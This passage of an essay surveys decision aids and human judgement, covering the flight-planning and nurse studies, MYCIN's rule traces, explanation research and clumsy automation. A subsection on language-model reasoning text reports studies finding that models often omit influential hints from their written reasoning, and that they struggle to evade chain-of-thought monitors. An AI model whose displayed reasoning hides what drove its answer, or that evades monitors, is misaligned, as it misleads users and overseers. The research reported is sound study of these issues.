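A more serious objection is that some users cannot do the task. A parent with a feverish child lacks even partial expertise in infectious disease, and a list of considerations for and against meningitis might only frighten her. She needs to know whether to go to hospital. Woods wrote that the assumption of incompetence is "almost always" unwarranted, which allows for exceptions like her, and he was thinking mainly of trained practitioners. Applying his argument to the general public would require further evidence. Even the parent knows things that are not in any program, such as how her child normally behaves, so an aid that gives her a plain answer should still help her report them.

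Woods accepts automated decisions in dangerous environments, where a machine may have to work alone. Inside a contaminated building, for example, nobody is there to read the machine's instruments or catch its mistakes, so its designers know they must provide for surprises in some other way, for instance by having it stop. The critique of the prosthesis applies to a different arrangement, in which the machine makes the decisions but still needs a person to supply its facts and rescue it from trouble.

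The instrument conception allows for users with weaknesses. Besides fixation on one explanation, Woods lists two others that studies had found in people at work. They are poor at judging whether one event would have occurred without another, and they have trouble finding and combining the data that matter at the moment. If attention is the problem, he would build an aid that helps the person focus on the relevant data. Such an aid makes up for a human shortcoming, as a prosthesis does, but its designer has found the particular step that goes wrong and left the rest of the diagnosis to the person.

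A user who lacks a capability may also acquire it later if the aid gives her the chance. According to Woods, developers of diagnostic programs sometimes dismissed efforts to provide good explanations because a user who became more skilled could leave and compete with the company. He gives no count of such cases, but where this happened, the lack of skill that justified the prosthesis was apparently partly the employer's choice.

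### Cognitive orthoses

In medicine, an artificial leg is a prosthesis, while a brace that supports a weak leg is an orthosis. In *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) apply this distinction to AI. They define an orthosis as a device that helps to correct or amplify an existing capability, and a prosthesis as one that replaces a missing one. Their favourite example of an orthosis is a pair of glasses, which improves sight without imitating an eye. Glasses "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". Alan Turing proposed the original test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Ford and colleagues think that researchers have too often measured AI systems against human performance, which they compare to complaining that aircraft, unlike birds, do not land in trees.

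An orthosis shares something with each of the other conceptions. The maker of glasses assumes that the wearer has a defect to correct, but the wearer still does the seeing and decides where to look. This makes the idea useful for the attention aid that Woods had in mind. However, the definition does not specify who controls the exchange. A hearing aid that suppresses background noise amplifies an existing capability, but it also selects what the wearer hears, and she may not know what she has missed. An orthosis can therefore raise some of the same worries as an oracle.

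The word "prosthesis" can mislead readers of the older literature. Ford and Hayes originally called their idea "cognitive prostheses", and Ford still used that name in *Toward Cognitive Prostheses* (2009). They meant AI that "amplifies, rather than replaces human intellectual ability". *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, by Neufeld, Callele and colleagues, quotes those words and applies the idea to a program that shares with its user the work of finding edges in an image. Ford and Hayes's sense of the term is close to what Roth and Woods called an instrument, and nearly the opposite of what they called a prosthesis. The 2015 definitions remove most of the conflict.

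Ford and colleagues also argue that how well an orthosis or prosthesis fits its user affects performance more than any other specific characteristic. Sometimes one design fits nearly everybody, and sometimes it has to suit the individual. They do not test this principle, but the invented programs A and B show how it could be true, because which program is better depends on the doctor. Program B beat the more accurate program A only because the doctor knew most of the infections it got wrong. A doctor who rarely sees those infections and accepts whatever program B prints would be right in 85 cases out of 100, five fewer than with program A.

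How well an aid fits its user can also change over time. Ford and colleagues see ageing people as an especially promising group for cognitive orthoses, because memory, verbal skill and abstract reasoning change with age and small strokes can alter them further. An aid that suits someone at 65 may do too little for her at 80. An optician can remeasure her eyes in a few minutes and change the lenses. The designer of a cognitive orthosis would need a comparable way to find out what she can still do for herself.

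## Brittleness and the person's own judgement

Users will eventually apply even a decision aid that fits them well to a case its designers did not foresee. Brittleness is a machine's tendency to fail sharply on such cases. The technicians Roth and colleagues observed encountered it when their problems fell outside the program's competence.

An error rate does not measure brittleness. For example, two programs that choose routes around storms might each be right for 95 flights in 100. The first makes its mistakes on close calls, where the two best routes are nearly equal, so its errors are scattered through the year and do little harm. The second is wrong whenever a storm departs from the forecast and right otherwise. It may have a perfect record in a calm month and then be wrong about every flight in the region on one stormy afternoon. Nobody gets a warning, because the bad routes look like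 the good ones on the screen.

The usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop" with the final decision. This works only if she can still exercise her own judgement after seeing the machine's answer, as the formula for joint accuracy assumed she could. Woods and others in the school also claimed that a failing machine can make a person perform worse than she would have without it.

### The flight-planning experiments

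Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how 30 airline pilots rerouted flights already in the air. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each spent about an hour and a half learning to use a planning program, then worked through the same four flights while thinking aloud.

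The program displayed the aircraft, the weather and the airways on a map, and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Layton and colleagues built three versions of it and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route himself by clicking on one navigation point after another. In the on-request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, he had both tools, and the computer also displayed its own route as soon as the flight came up.

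One flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to test brittleness. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. With the strictest limits on turbulence and rain, the computer proposed an eastern route, which was the one shown in the automatic version. This route ran between two severe storms that could have merged, as summer storms in Texas can do at short notice. The program did not allow for this because it treated the forecast as fact. Slightly looser limits produced a more sensible route to the west.

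One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the on-request version and four of the ten with the automatic version. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But that ratio compares four pilots with one. If the design had made no difference and five of the twenty pilots in the sketch-only and automatic groups were going to choose the eastern route anyway, chance alone would have split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

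A flight from Portland to the Chicago area provides firmer evidence that the proposals influenced the pilots. All 30 went north of the storm. In each of the two groups that could get routes from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took exactly the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Differences this large would occur by chance fewer than four times in a thousand. Because both routes were reasonable, the experiment only suggests that a proposal can make pilots choose badly, though it shows convincingly that a proposal changes what they choose.

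On a third flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's proposals helped. Four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flight. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind display. Of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the computer, nineteen took the faster route north of the storm. On the last flight, which had fewer plausible routes, the version of the program made no clear difference.

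### How a proposal changed the pilots' thinking

The pilots who chose the eastern route were hardly accepting the computer's proposal blindly. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route for the Cheyenne flight, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those with the on-request version.

Several of the pilots went wrong at a later step. They worked out the western route, checked it for turbulence, and rejected it solely because they found a moderate amount at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They had no other alternative in mind, so they fell back on the computer's eastern route without comparing the two routes as a whole or considering how uncertain the weather around the eastern one was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. A person can therefore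 accept a computer's proposal because it is still on the screen after they have found a fault in every alternative.

The Portland flight showed a different mechanism. A pilot who sketched his route had to choose one leg at a time, and at one point he had to decide whether to stay north of the storm or start turning towards Chicago. He zoomed in on the map to see the options and saw that turning would take him close to the forecast storm, which made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the twenty pilots with access to the computer's routes never looked closely at this choice. They viewed the finished route on the national map, saw that it cleared the weather, and accepted it.

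The sketchers had doubts because building a route put the relevant part of the map in front of them, not because they started out more sceptical than the others. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not expected the sketchers to choose a more cautious route on this flight. As designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather, much as the pilots with the automatic version had.

They therefore call "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, make the same complaint about "human error", which they think should start an investigation rather than conclude it. They recall that in 1947 official investigations blamed pilots for a series of military crashes, but Paul Fitts (of the Fitts lists) and a colleague found that the displays and controls regularly led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong lever. Warning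 pilots to be more careful would not have changed those displays and controls. Similarly, telling an airline pilot to trust the computer less would not show him which part of the map to examine.

Having people do the work themselves only partly solves the problem. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route on the Cheyenne flight did so without a proposal from the computer. At each point he picked the next leg that looked farthest from a storm, and he never compared east with west. Another sketcher went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead display the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They add that pilots might then fixate on those two routes and miss a better one.

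A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a proposal shown early can shape how a person assesses the situation as well as which plan she picks. An early proposal can therefore distort the judgement she needs to filter the machine's answers.

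### Nurses and misleading predictions

Layton and colleagues had ten pilots in each group, too few to establish how much harm a bad proposal does. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods, all at Ohio State University, addressed that question with far more people in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They summarise the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

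The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed the records of ten past intensive-care patients, including vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient, up to 10. They did this under four conditions. In one, they had no AI. In another, they saw the program's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In a third, the program marked the data relevant to the patient's health, and in a fourth, they saw both the prediction and the marks.

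A good rater is more concerned about patients who are heading for an emergency than about those who are not. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better at this when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well people told the two kinds of patient apart without help. Suppose that unaided nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 53% to 67% would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A loss of 96% would almost close it. A loss of 120% would reverse it, so that the nurses were slightly more worried about the patients who were in no danger.

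The program did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, so each could have made up for some of the other's weaknesses. But when the program gave a misleading prediction for one of these easy cases, participants consistently got the case wrong because they didn't use what they knew to correct it.

Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They argue that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were neither being lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the program. This argument fits what the pilots said aloud as they worked, but it is harder to establish from ratings, which record people's conclusions but not their reasoning. Marking the relevant data did little to protect participants from wrong predictions, which bears on whether explanations help people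 catch errors. Rayo, quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The study is much larger than the pilots' Cheyenne flight, so it gives much stronger evidence that a bad answer can be worse than none. It is less clear how well the result applies to a hospital ward, since most participants were undergraduates. A nurse at work can walk to the bedside, take another reading or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a bad prediction. But she is likely to be busier and more tired than a student in a study.

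Both sets of experiments also come from researchers within cognitive systems engineering. Woods sat on Layton's dissertation committee at Ohio State, where Smith ran a laboratory in the field. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, but the claim would be more secure if researchers with no stake in it had obtained the same result.

### Testing with right and wrong answers

Morey, Rayo and Woods used the nurse study to argue for a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which their laboratory had been developing since 2020. Testers choose cases from the relevant field, ranging from routine to very hard, and make sure the machine does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. People then work through the cases with and without the machine. The testers report people's results separately for each level of machine performance rather than averaging them into one score.

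The separate results matter because very different aids can have the same average. One program might help a nurse slightly with every patient, while another might help her a lot with most patients but make her judgements much worse with a few. A hospital might reasonably buy only the first, or buy the second and give nurses some way to check it, but it could not tell the two apart from a single figure. The test of MYCIN had the same limitation, since it produced one percentage for ten cases.

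According to the essay in AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a machine's mistakes. Layton and colleagues likewise found no apparent link between pilots' performance and their experience with flying or computers. If that is right, a hospital cannot avoid the test by giving the program only to senior staff.

Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that fixing the failures a test exposes is not enough, because any test leaves other failures undiscovered and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather developers focus on helping people notice the machine's errors and recover from them.

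Its authors acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than running a program on stored data, and that it takes skill to choose the cases and analyse the results. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants, so few organisations are likely to match the scale of the nurse study.

The method is also limited because testers can include only the machine failures they have found or can imagine, while the dangerous failures of a brittle system are those nobody has thought of. This matters less if people respond to a wrong answer in much the same way whatever caused it. A nurse who accepts a misleading 10% risk estimate because it is printed in front of her may do so whether the error came from a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data. But some unforeseen failures will be easier to spot than the ones in the test, and some will be harder.

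### Does it matter if misleading cases are rare?

A developer could object that these experiments overstate the harm. Layton and colleagues chose the Cheyenne flight because the computer's proposal was poor, and the nurse study's most striking figures come from the most misleading predictions. If such cases are rare, the aids' everyday benefits could easily outweigh the harm.

The arithmetic gives this objection some support. Let m be the share of cases in which the machine misleads, G the average gain in the other cases and L the average loss in the misleading ones. The average change in performance is

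(1 − m)G − mL,

which is positive as long as m is less than G / (G + L). Taking the middle of each range in the nurse study, G is 60 and L is 108. The program would then have to mislead nurses in about 36% of cases before it did more harm than good on average. This assumes that every prediction is as helpful as the best ones or as harmful as the worst, which is certainly too simple, but no hospital would knowingly use a program that was badly wrong a third of the time.

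However, the calculation gives a point of lost performance the same weight wherever it occurs. The flight experiments show why that can be a mistake. On the Oakland flight, 40% of sketchers took a route that was about eight minutes slower, and nobody with the automatic version did, so automatic proposals saved an average of 3.2 minutes per pilot. On the Cheyenne flight, automatic proposals raised the share of pilots who chose the poor route from 10% to 40%.

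Suppose flights like the Oakland one are a hundred times as common as flights like the Cheyenne one. For every hundred Oakland-type flights, the proposals save 320 minutes, while on the one Cheyenne-type flight they add an average of 0.3 poor choices. The airline saves about 1,070 minutes (320 / 0.3), or nearly 18 hours, for each additional pilot who heads between the storms.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to that pilot. If he can see the storms closing and turn away in time, he may lose half an hour, and the airline still gains far more than it loses. If one in a thousand such choices ended in a crash, the airline would lose an aircraft and everyone on board for about every 18,000 hours of flying time saved, and no airline would accept that. The percentages are rough because they come from groups of ten pilots, but the answer depends much more on how serious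 the rare error is than on their exact values. The average can also understate a program's value, as when a hospital's program mostly prevents missed emergencies and its misleading predictions mostly send nurses to check on patients who turn out to be fine.

The objection also depends on knowing how rare the misleading cases are. If m were an ordinary error rate, a developer could estimate it from past cases and expect it to stay roughly the same. But for a brittle machine, m depends on how often it meets conditions its designers overlooked, and past records may not include any of these. An airline that tested the flight planner for a winter on routes with settled weather might estimate m as close to zero, then find it much higher on summer flights across Texas.

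## Rule traces as explanations

A doctor might catch more of a program's wrong answers if she could see how the program reached them. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, she could type WHY or HOW instead of answering to see rules from its chain of inference. This kind of explanation, a list of the rules a program applied, is called a rule trace.

The feature began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN group's collected work. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP code. The group realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with WHY, added HOW, and let the user follow the chain of reasoning up to the program's main goal. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement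 for a consultation program.

### How WHY and HOW worked

In *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program that produced these traces, Davis reproduces part of a case that resembles Fred Braun's, with Gram-negative rods in the blood. MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient has weakened immune defences. She types WHY, and the program prints rule 085. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the culture came from blood, the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped. If the patient's defences are also weak, there is weak evidence (strength 0.3) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut.

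She types WHY again to find out why the family matters. MYCIN prints rule 093, which gives weak evidence that the organism is *Proteus* if its family is "not known with certainty". MYCIN reasons backwards from its main goal, so each WHY moves one step up the chain, from the question on the screen towards that goal.

The HOW command moves down the chain. When she types it for the condition about the family, the program lists rule 085, which is in use; rule 084, which has already given evidence of 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae; and two other rules that may apply later. It also defines "not known with certainty" as a certainty factor of at least 0.2 but less than 1.

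A long chain can show the doctor many trivial steps, such as the rule that classifies a Gram-positive rod as a Gram-positive rod. Davis therefore let her type a number after WHY to cover more of the chain at once. He measured the length of each step as the negative logarithm of the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a certainty factor of 1 and therefore a length of zero. A rule of strength 0.2 is about seven times as long as one of strength 0.8, since −log 0.2 is 0.70 and −log 0.8 is 0.10. Davis admitted that this measure had no formal justification and did not account for what the user already knew.

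To make this possible, he had MYCIN record every attempt to apply a rule, and TEIRESIAS built its answers from that record. He put accuracy ahead of readability and wrote of resisting the temptation to "dress things up just a bit", because a flattering account would be useless for finding faults. But the record covered only rules, and MYCIN chose drugs partly with LISP code that limited the number of drugs and their side effects. A doctor could therefore examine how MYCIN had identified the organism more fully than how it had chosen gentamicin. Clancey, another member of the group, later worked on moving the drug procedure into rules so that the program could explain it.

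### What the rules left out

Davis also described a question that his program could not answer. Rule 050 gives weak evidence that certain Gram-negative rods are *Pseudomonas* if the patient caught the infection in hospital. A student may well want to know why this rule is true. It holds because some bacteria are very common in hospitals, but nobody had put that fact into the program.

William Clancey had noticed the same gap soon after he joined the project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay that April about why the "tetracycline rule" was so hard to understand. The rule steers MYCIN away from tetracycline, an antibiotic, when the patient is a young child. It doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently.

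A doctor who has only the rule can obey it or ignore it, but one who knows the reason for it can see that saving the child matters more than avoiding stained teeth if no other drug will work. The missing knowledge therefore matters most in the unusual cases where a brittle program is likely to fail, because the doctor then has to judge whether a rule still applies.

Clancey later built GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He described it in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* as a way to test the assumption that students would understand rules taken from experts. The rules turned out not to be enough, and he argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that a program should also make three other kinds of knowledge explicit. Support knowledge is the reason a rule holds, as with the stained teeth. Structural knowledge organises the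 subject, for example by grouping diseases into families. Strategic knowledge determines what to consider first.

The order of a rule's conditions can encode strategy that the rule doesn't state. If a rule requires that the patient is an adult and an alcoholic, in that order, the program will never ask about a child's drinking. But on the screen, the two conditions look like equal pieces of medical evidence. Clancey's next program, NEOMYCIN, kept its diagnostic strategy in separate rules that didn't mention any particular disease. This let it explain why it was pursuing a line of questions, although a general strategy rule means little to a doctor until the program connects it to her patient.

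William Swartout traced the problem to the way people write programs. Programmers need to know why a step is reasonable when they write it, but the code works without that knowledge, so they leave it out. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) had a second program write the consultation program, starting from general goals, facts about the subject and principles for using them. XPLAIN recorded this process and drew its justifications from the record.

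He tested the idea by rebuilding much of a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug. Both digitalis and high blood calcium make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. XPLAIN could give this as the reason for asking about calcium and for lowering the dose when calcium was high, whereas a trace of the code would have shown only that the dose went down.

At Ohio State University, a group under B. Chandrasekaran sorted explanations by the knowledge they require. *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) illustrates the kinds with invented exchanges. A program asked why a patient has cholestasis, a blockage of bile, needs only a trace to cite the jaundice and the X-ray. It needs a record of its strategy to explain that it never considered high pressure in the vein to the liver because it had already ruled out circulatory diseases in general. To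 explain why jaundice points to cholestasis at all, it has to justify a piece of its own knowledge, perhaps with a textbook page, past cases or a model of how bile flows.

All three lines of work produced fuller explanations, but these do not necessarily help users reject more wrong advice. Swartout judged XPLAIN's explanations better than those of the earlier adviser, but he did not show that doctors who read them rejected more wrong doses.

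### Explaining in the middle of the work

Cognitive engineers had a different complaint, which giving the program better knowledge would not have resolved. In the consultations that Woods criticised, the explanation usually came after the machine had reached a solution and served to justify it. MYCIN was a partial exception, because a doctor could ask WHY during the consultation. But WHY showed only the line of reasoning that the program had already taken up, so she could not use it to find out how the program would evaluate her own idea.

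A trace also takes time to read. The two WHYs and one HOW about weakened defences run to roughly 250 words, which take about a minute to read. A doctor at a desk can spare that minute, but an anaesthetist whose patient's heart rate is falling cannot, even though that is when she would most want to know what a machine has detected.

For *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, Johannesen, Cook and Woods (1994) observed anaesthetists during brain surgery and compared the way colleagues help each other with the way an AI system provides diagnoses and explanations. Anaesthetists have to find the cause of a problem while keeping the patient alive, so they cannot stop the case to discuss it. The researchers were particularly interested in how the anaesthetists kept one another aware of the patient's condition and the progress of the diagnosis.

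An exchange from the same kind of operation shows how little two people may need to say. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a senior anaesthetist who leaves during a quiet stretch to check on another case. The patient's heart rate drops. The resident, a doctor in training, treats it and pages the senior, but the treatment overshoots and the heart beats too fast. The senior walks in, glances at the monitors and says, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning fast. The resident answers, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

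From the resident's reply, the senior can work out that the heart had been too slow, that it is fast now because this was corrected, and that the resident has noticed and is not alarmed, since in this operation a fast heart is safer than a slow one. He can infer this because both doctors can see the monitors and know the operation, and he remembers how the patient was when he left. They can go straight on to what caused the drop. Klein and colleagues attribute such brevity to common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and keep up to date in order to coordinate.

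MYCIN could not have answered as the resident did, even with perfect medical knowledge. Its builders found that it handled each question without reference to earlier exchanges and often misread what the user wanted to know. It also had no record of what the doctor had seen for herself. A program with such a record could leave out what she already knew, which makes up most of a typical trace.

The exchange is a single example, and it comes from people who had trained for years in the same work. It does not show that equally short remarks from a machine would be as useful. If the machine misjudged what the doctor knows, a terse remark could easily mislead her. The theory behind the example is also disputed. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering common ground*, tried to apply it to talk in an operating room and found common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory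 mechanism". But one can doubt the metaphor and still accept that the resident's remark depended on what the senior already knew.

### Traces for programmers, arguments for users

The MYCIN team reported that both the programmers and the medical experts who built expert systems found rule traces valuable for debugging. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of the field, agrees that they helped with debugging but finds them of limited value to most users. The difference makes sense because a programmer, unlike most users, already suspects a fault, knows what the rules are supposed to do and has time to look for it.

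Traces can also help users find their own mistakes. When a doctor types HOW about a fact she entered herself, the program cites the number of the question she answered. The technician who touched the wrong pin and entered a zero might have noticed her mistake if a trace had listed "no voltage at the connector" among the established facts, though she would still have needed a reason to look at the trace.

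If users and programmers need different things, a designer can build the user's explanation separately. Chandrasekaran calls this "concocting" an explanation and compares it to a mathematical proof, which can persuade a reader without retracing how the mathematician found the theorem. Michael Wick and William Thompson developed the approach in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992). Their program used its own knowledge of the subject to build a new argument for the expert system's conclusion, including only as much of the original reasoning as the audience needed.

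The comparison with proofs is limited. A reader who checks every step of a proof knows that the theorem is true, regardless of how its author found it, but a medical argument can consist entirely of true statements and still support the wrong diagnosis if it omits a finding that counts against that diagnosis. If misapplying a rule led the expert system to the wrong diagnosis, a trace would contain the mistake, while a reconstruction might replace it with something more plausible, which Davis had tried to avoid by putting accuracy first.

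Most of the evidence on users is about whether explanations persuade them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) gave 20 auditors the output of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. Justifications were the most effective at getting the auditors to accept the system's conclusions. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view of what was missing, but acceptance does not show whether the auditors became better at filtering.

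### The reasoning text of language models

Many of the language models behind chatbots now write out their working before they answer, and some products display it. The working reads like a much more fluent rule trace, with steps, doubts and changes of mind, but it does not record the model's calculations. Every rule in MYCIN's trace was one that the program had tried, and the certainty factors on the screen were the numbers it calculated with. A language model produces each word by arithmetic on the words before it, including those in its own working. The working therefore affects the answer, but it can leave out something that influenced the result.

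Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that she suspects meningitis, and it returns meningitis with a page of reasoning that cites only the symptoms. She may take this for an independent second opinion when the answer is partly based on her own suspicion.

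These rates come from models their makers have since replaced, and from hints that a model can use without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks too hard to do without written working, and the models had difficulty keeping the relevant steps out of the text. So the displayed reasoning is probably a better guide to how a model did a long calculation than to why it preferred one plausible diagnosis to another.

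Users may not see a model's original reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Woods had heard a similar concern in the 1980s from sellers of expert systems, who worried that enough rule traces would help a competitor build a similar product.

Even a faithful explanation helps a person filter answers only if she uses it to tell good ones from bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. In the formula for joint accuracy, that raises a, the chance of accepting a right answer, but lowers r, the chance of rejecting a wrong one. These explanations were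 supporting details attached to the answers, and a long display of the system's working might affect people differently.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still notice a contradiction, and she can use a source to check a claim without trusting the model's account of how it reached the answer. She can use a textbook page, the plainest of Chandrasekaran's justifications, in the same way.

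## Clumsy automation

People often most need to check a machine when they have the least time to read an explanation or look up a source. Clumsy automation makes this worse because it saves work when little is happening but adds work when the person is busiest. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews at the University of Miami, coined the term.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots generally liked the aircraft, which had a highly automated cockpit, but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload.

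Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, point out that work in a cockpit or an operating room alternates between quiet and busy periods, so the average workload can hide the problem. Suppose a pilot has 20 minutes of work to do during a two-hour cruise and 12 minutes of work in the last 15 minutes before landing. A new computer cuts the work during the cruise to 8 minutes but raises the work before landing to 16. The pilot's total falls from 32 minutes to 24, but 16 minutes of work now have to fit into 15.

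Woods and colleagues argue that the pattern is common because people need more information and have to communicate more when something goes wrong or the pace picks up. If they get their information through a computer, they also have to operate the computer more. The extra work stays small in routine cases, which are often the ones designers have in mind.

### Ironies, bad menus and surprises

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "The ironies of automation" (1983), which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) summarise in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate. She also has to monitor a control system that her employer installed because it was cheaper or more reliable than she was. The more advanced the system, the more crucial her contribution may be. A chemical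 plant that ran itself for a year and then broke down would have these problems even if its computer were effortless to use. Bainbridge was concerned with which work remains for the operator and whether the operator can still do it, while clumsiness depends on when the machine adds to the operator's work.

Clumsy automation also differs from ordinary poor usability. A confusing menu is a nuisance at any time, but it makes a device clumsy only if people need it when they are busy. Woods and colleagues note that the devices they studied more or less met the usual guidelines for making data available and legible. Someone testing them at a quiet desk would probably have approved them.

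An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. A surprise in a quiet period can puzzle the operator for only a moment, but one in a busy period adds the work of finding out what the machine is doing, so surprises and clumsiness often occur together.

### A new monitor in the operating room

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed anaesthetists using a new computerised monitoring system during 22 heart and chest operations. The system replaced four separate devices with a single screen, which the anaesthetist controlled through layers of menus (Lintern and Motavalli, 2018, *Healthcare information systems*).

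When a surgeon lifts the heart to feel its blood vessels, the patient's blood pressure can fall quickly, and the surgeon relies on the anaesthetist to call out the figures. The old device drew the pressure as a wave, which made it easy to infer a sudden change. The new screen by default showed numbers that updated too slowly to keep up with the pressure. Anaesthetists learned to estimate the true pressure from these numbers, but inexperienced residents sometimes failed to, and surgeons complained.

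The anaesthetists eventually set up a window that displayed all the blood pressures on a fixed scale, but it disappeared whenever they measured cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps. One measurement takes 10 to 30 seconds and can be unreliable, so anaesthetists often take two or three in a row. They took these measurements most often at the stage of the operation when they were most worried about a sudden change in pressure. Each measurement required at least three menu selections on the new device, compared with one button press on the old one. Anaesthetists who made a wrong selection could end up in a part of the menus they seldom used, and then had to go back to the top and start again.

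Cook and Woods distinguish two ways the staff coped. In system tailoring, they changed the device. The computer sometimes covered the pressure window automatically. One anaesthetist discovered that filling the rest of the screen with modules that displayed nothing useful kept the window in place. According to the passage that Hollnagel and Dekker quote, technicians connected, labelled and zeroed the sensors before each operation and called up the window. The staff came to call this laborious arrangement the "normal" screen.

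In task tailoring, the staff changed their own work. Woods and colleagues, drawing on earlier observations of such a system, report that doctors tried to deal with the computer during quiet periods and stuck to fixed routines to avoid getting lost in the menus. The staff were trying to correct the timing that made the system clumsy, but they could not put off measuring cardiac output until a quieter moment.

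The staff were still learning the system, so some of these difficulties probably faded with practice. But the screen could not show both windows at once, however experienced the staff became. Twenty-two operations are too few to establish whether patients fared worse.

### Pilots and flight management computers

A flight management computer can fly an airliner along a route pilots enter on a keyboard. It has many modes, or settings that determine what it controls and to what target, and at least five of them change altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of how Boeing 737-300 pilots used the computer.

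They first surveyed 887 pilots at one airline, asking for occasions when the computer had surprised them, and received 135 replies. Fifty-four reports concerned data that the computer had rejected. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, which did not all accept the same format, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right one. These problems often arose when pilots were short of time, and in some cases they contributed to the aircraft departing from its assigned altitude.

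Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, if the climb or descent rate a pilot has set pushes the airspeed out of its target range, the computer switches to a different mode, and the rate may change dramatically. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a problem to report were probably more likely to do so, so the reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

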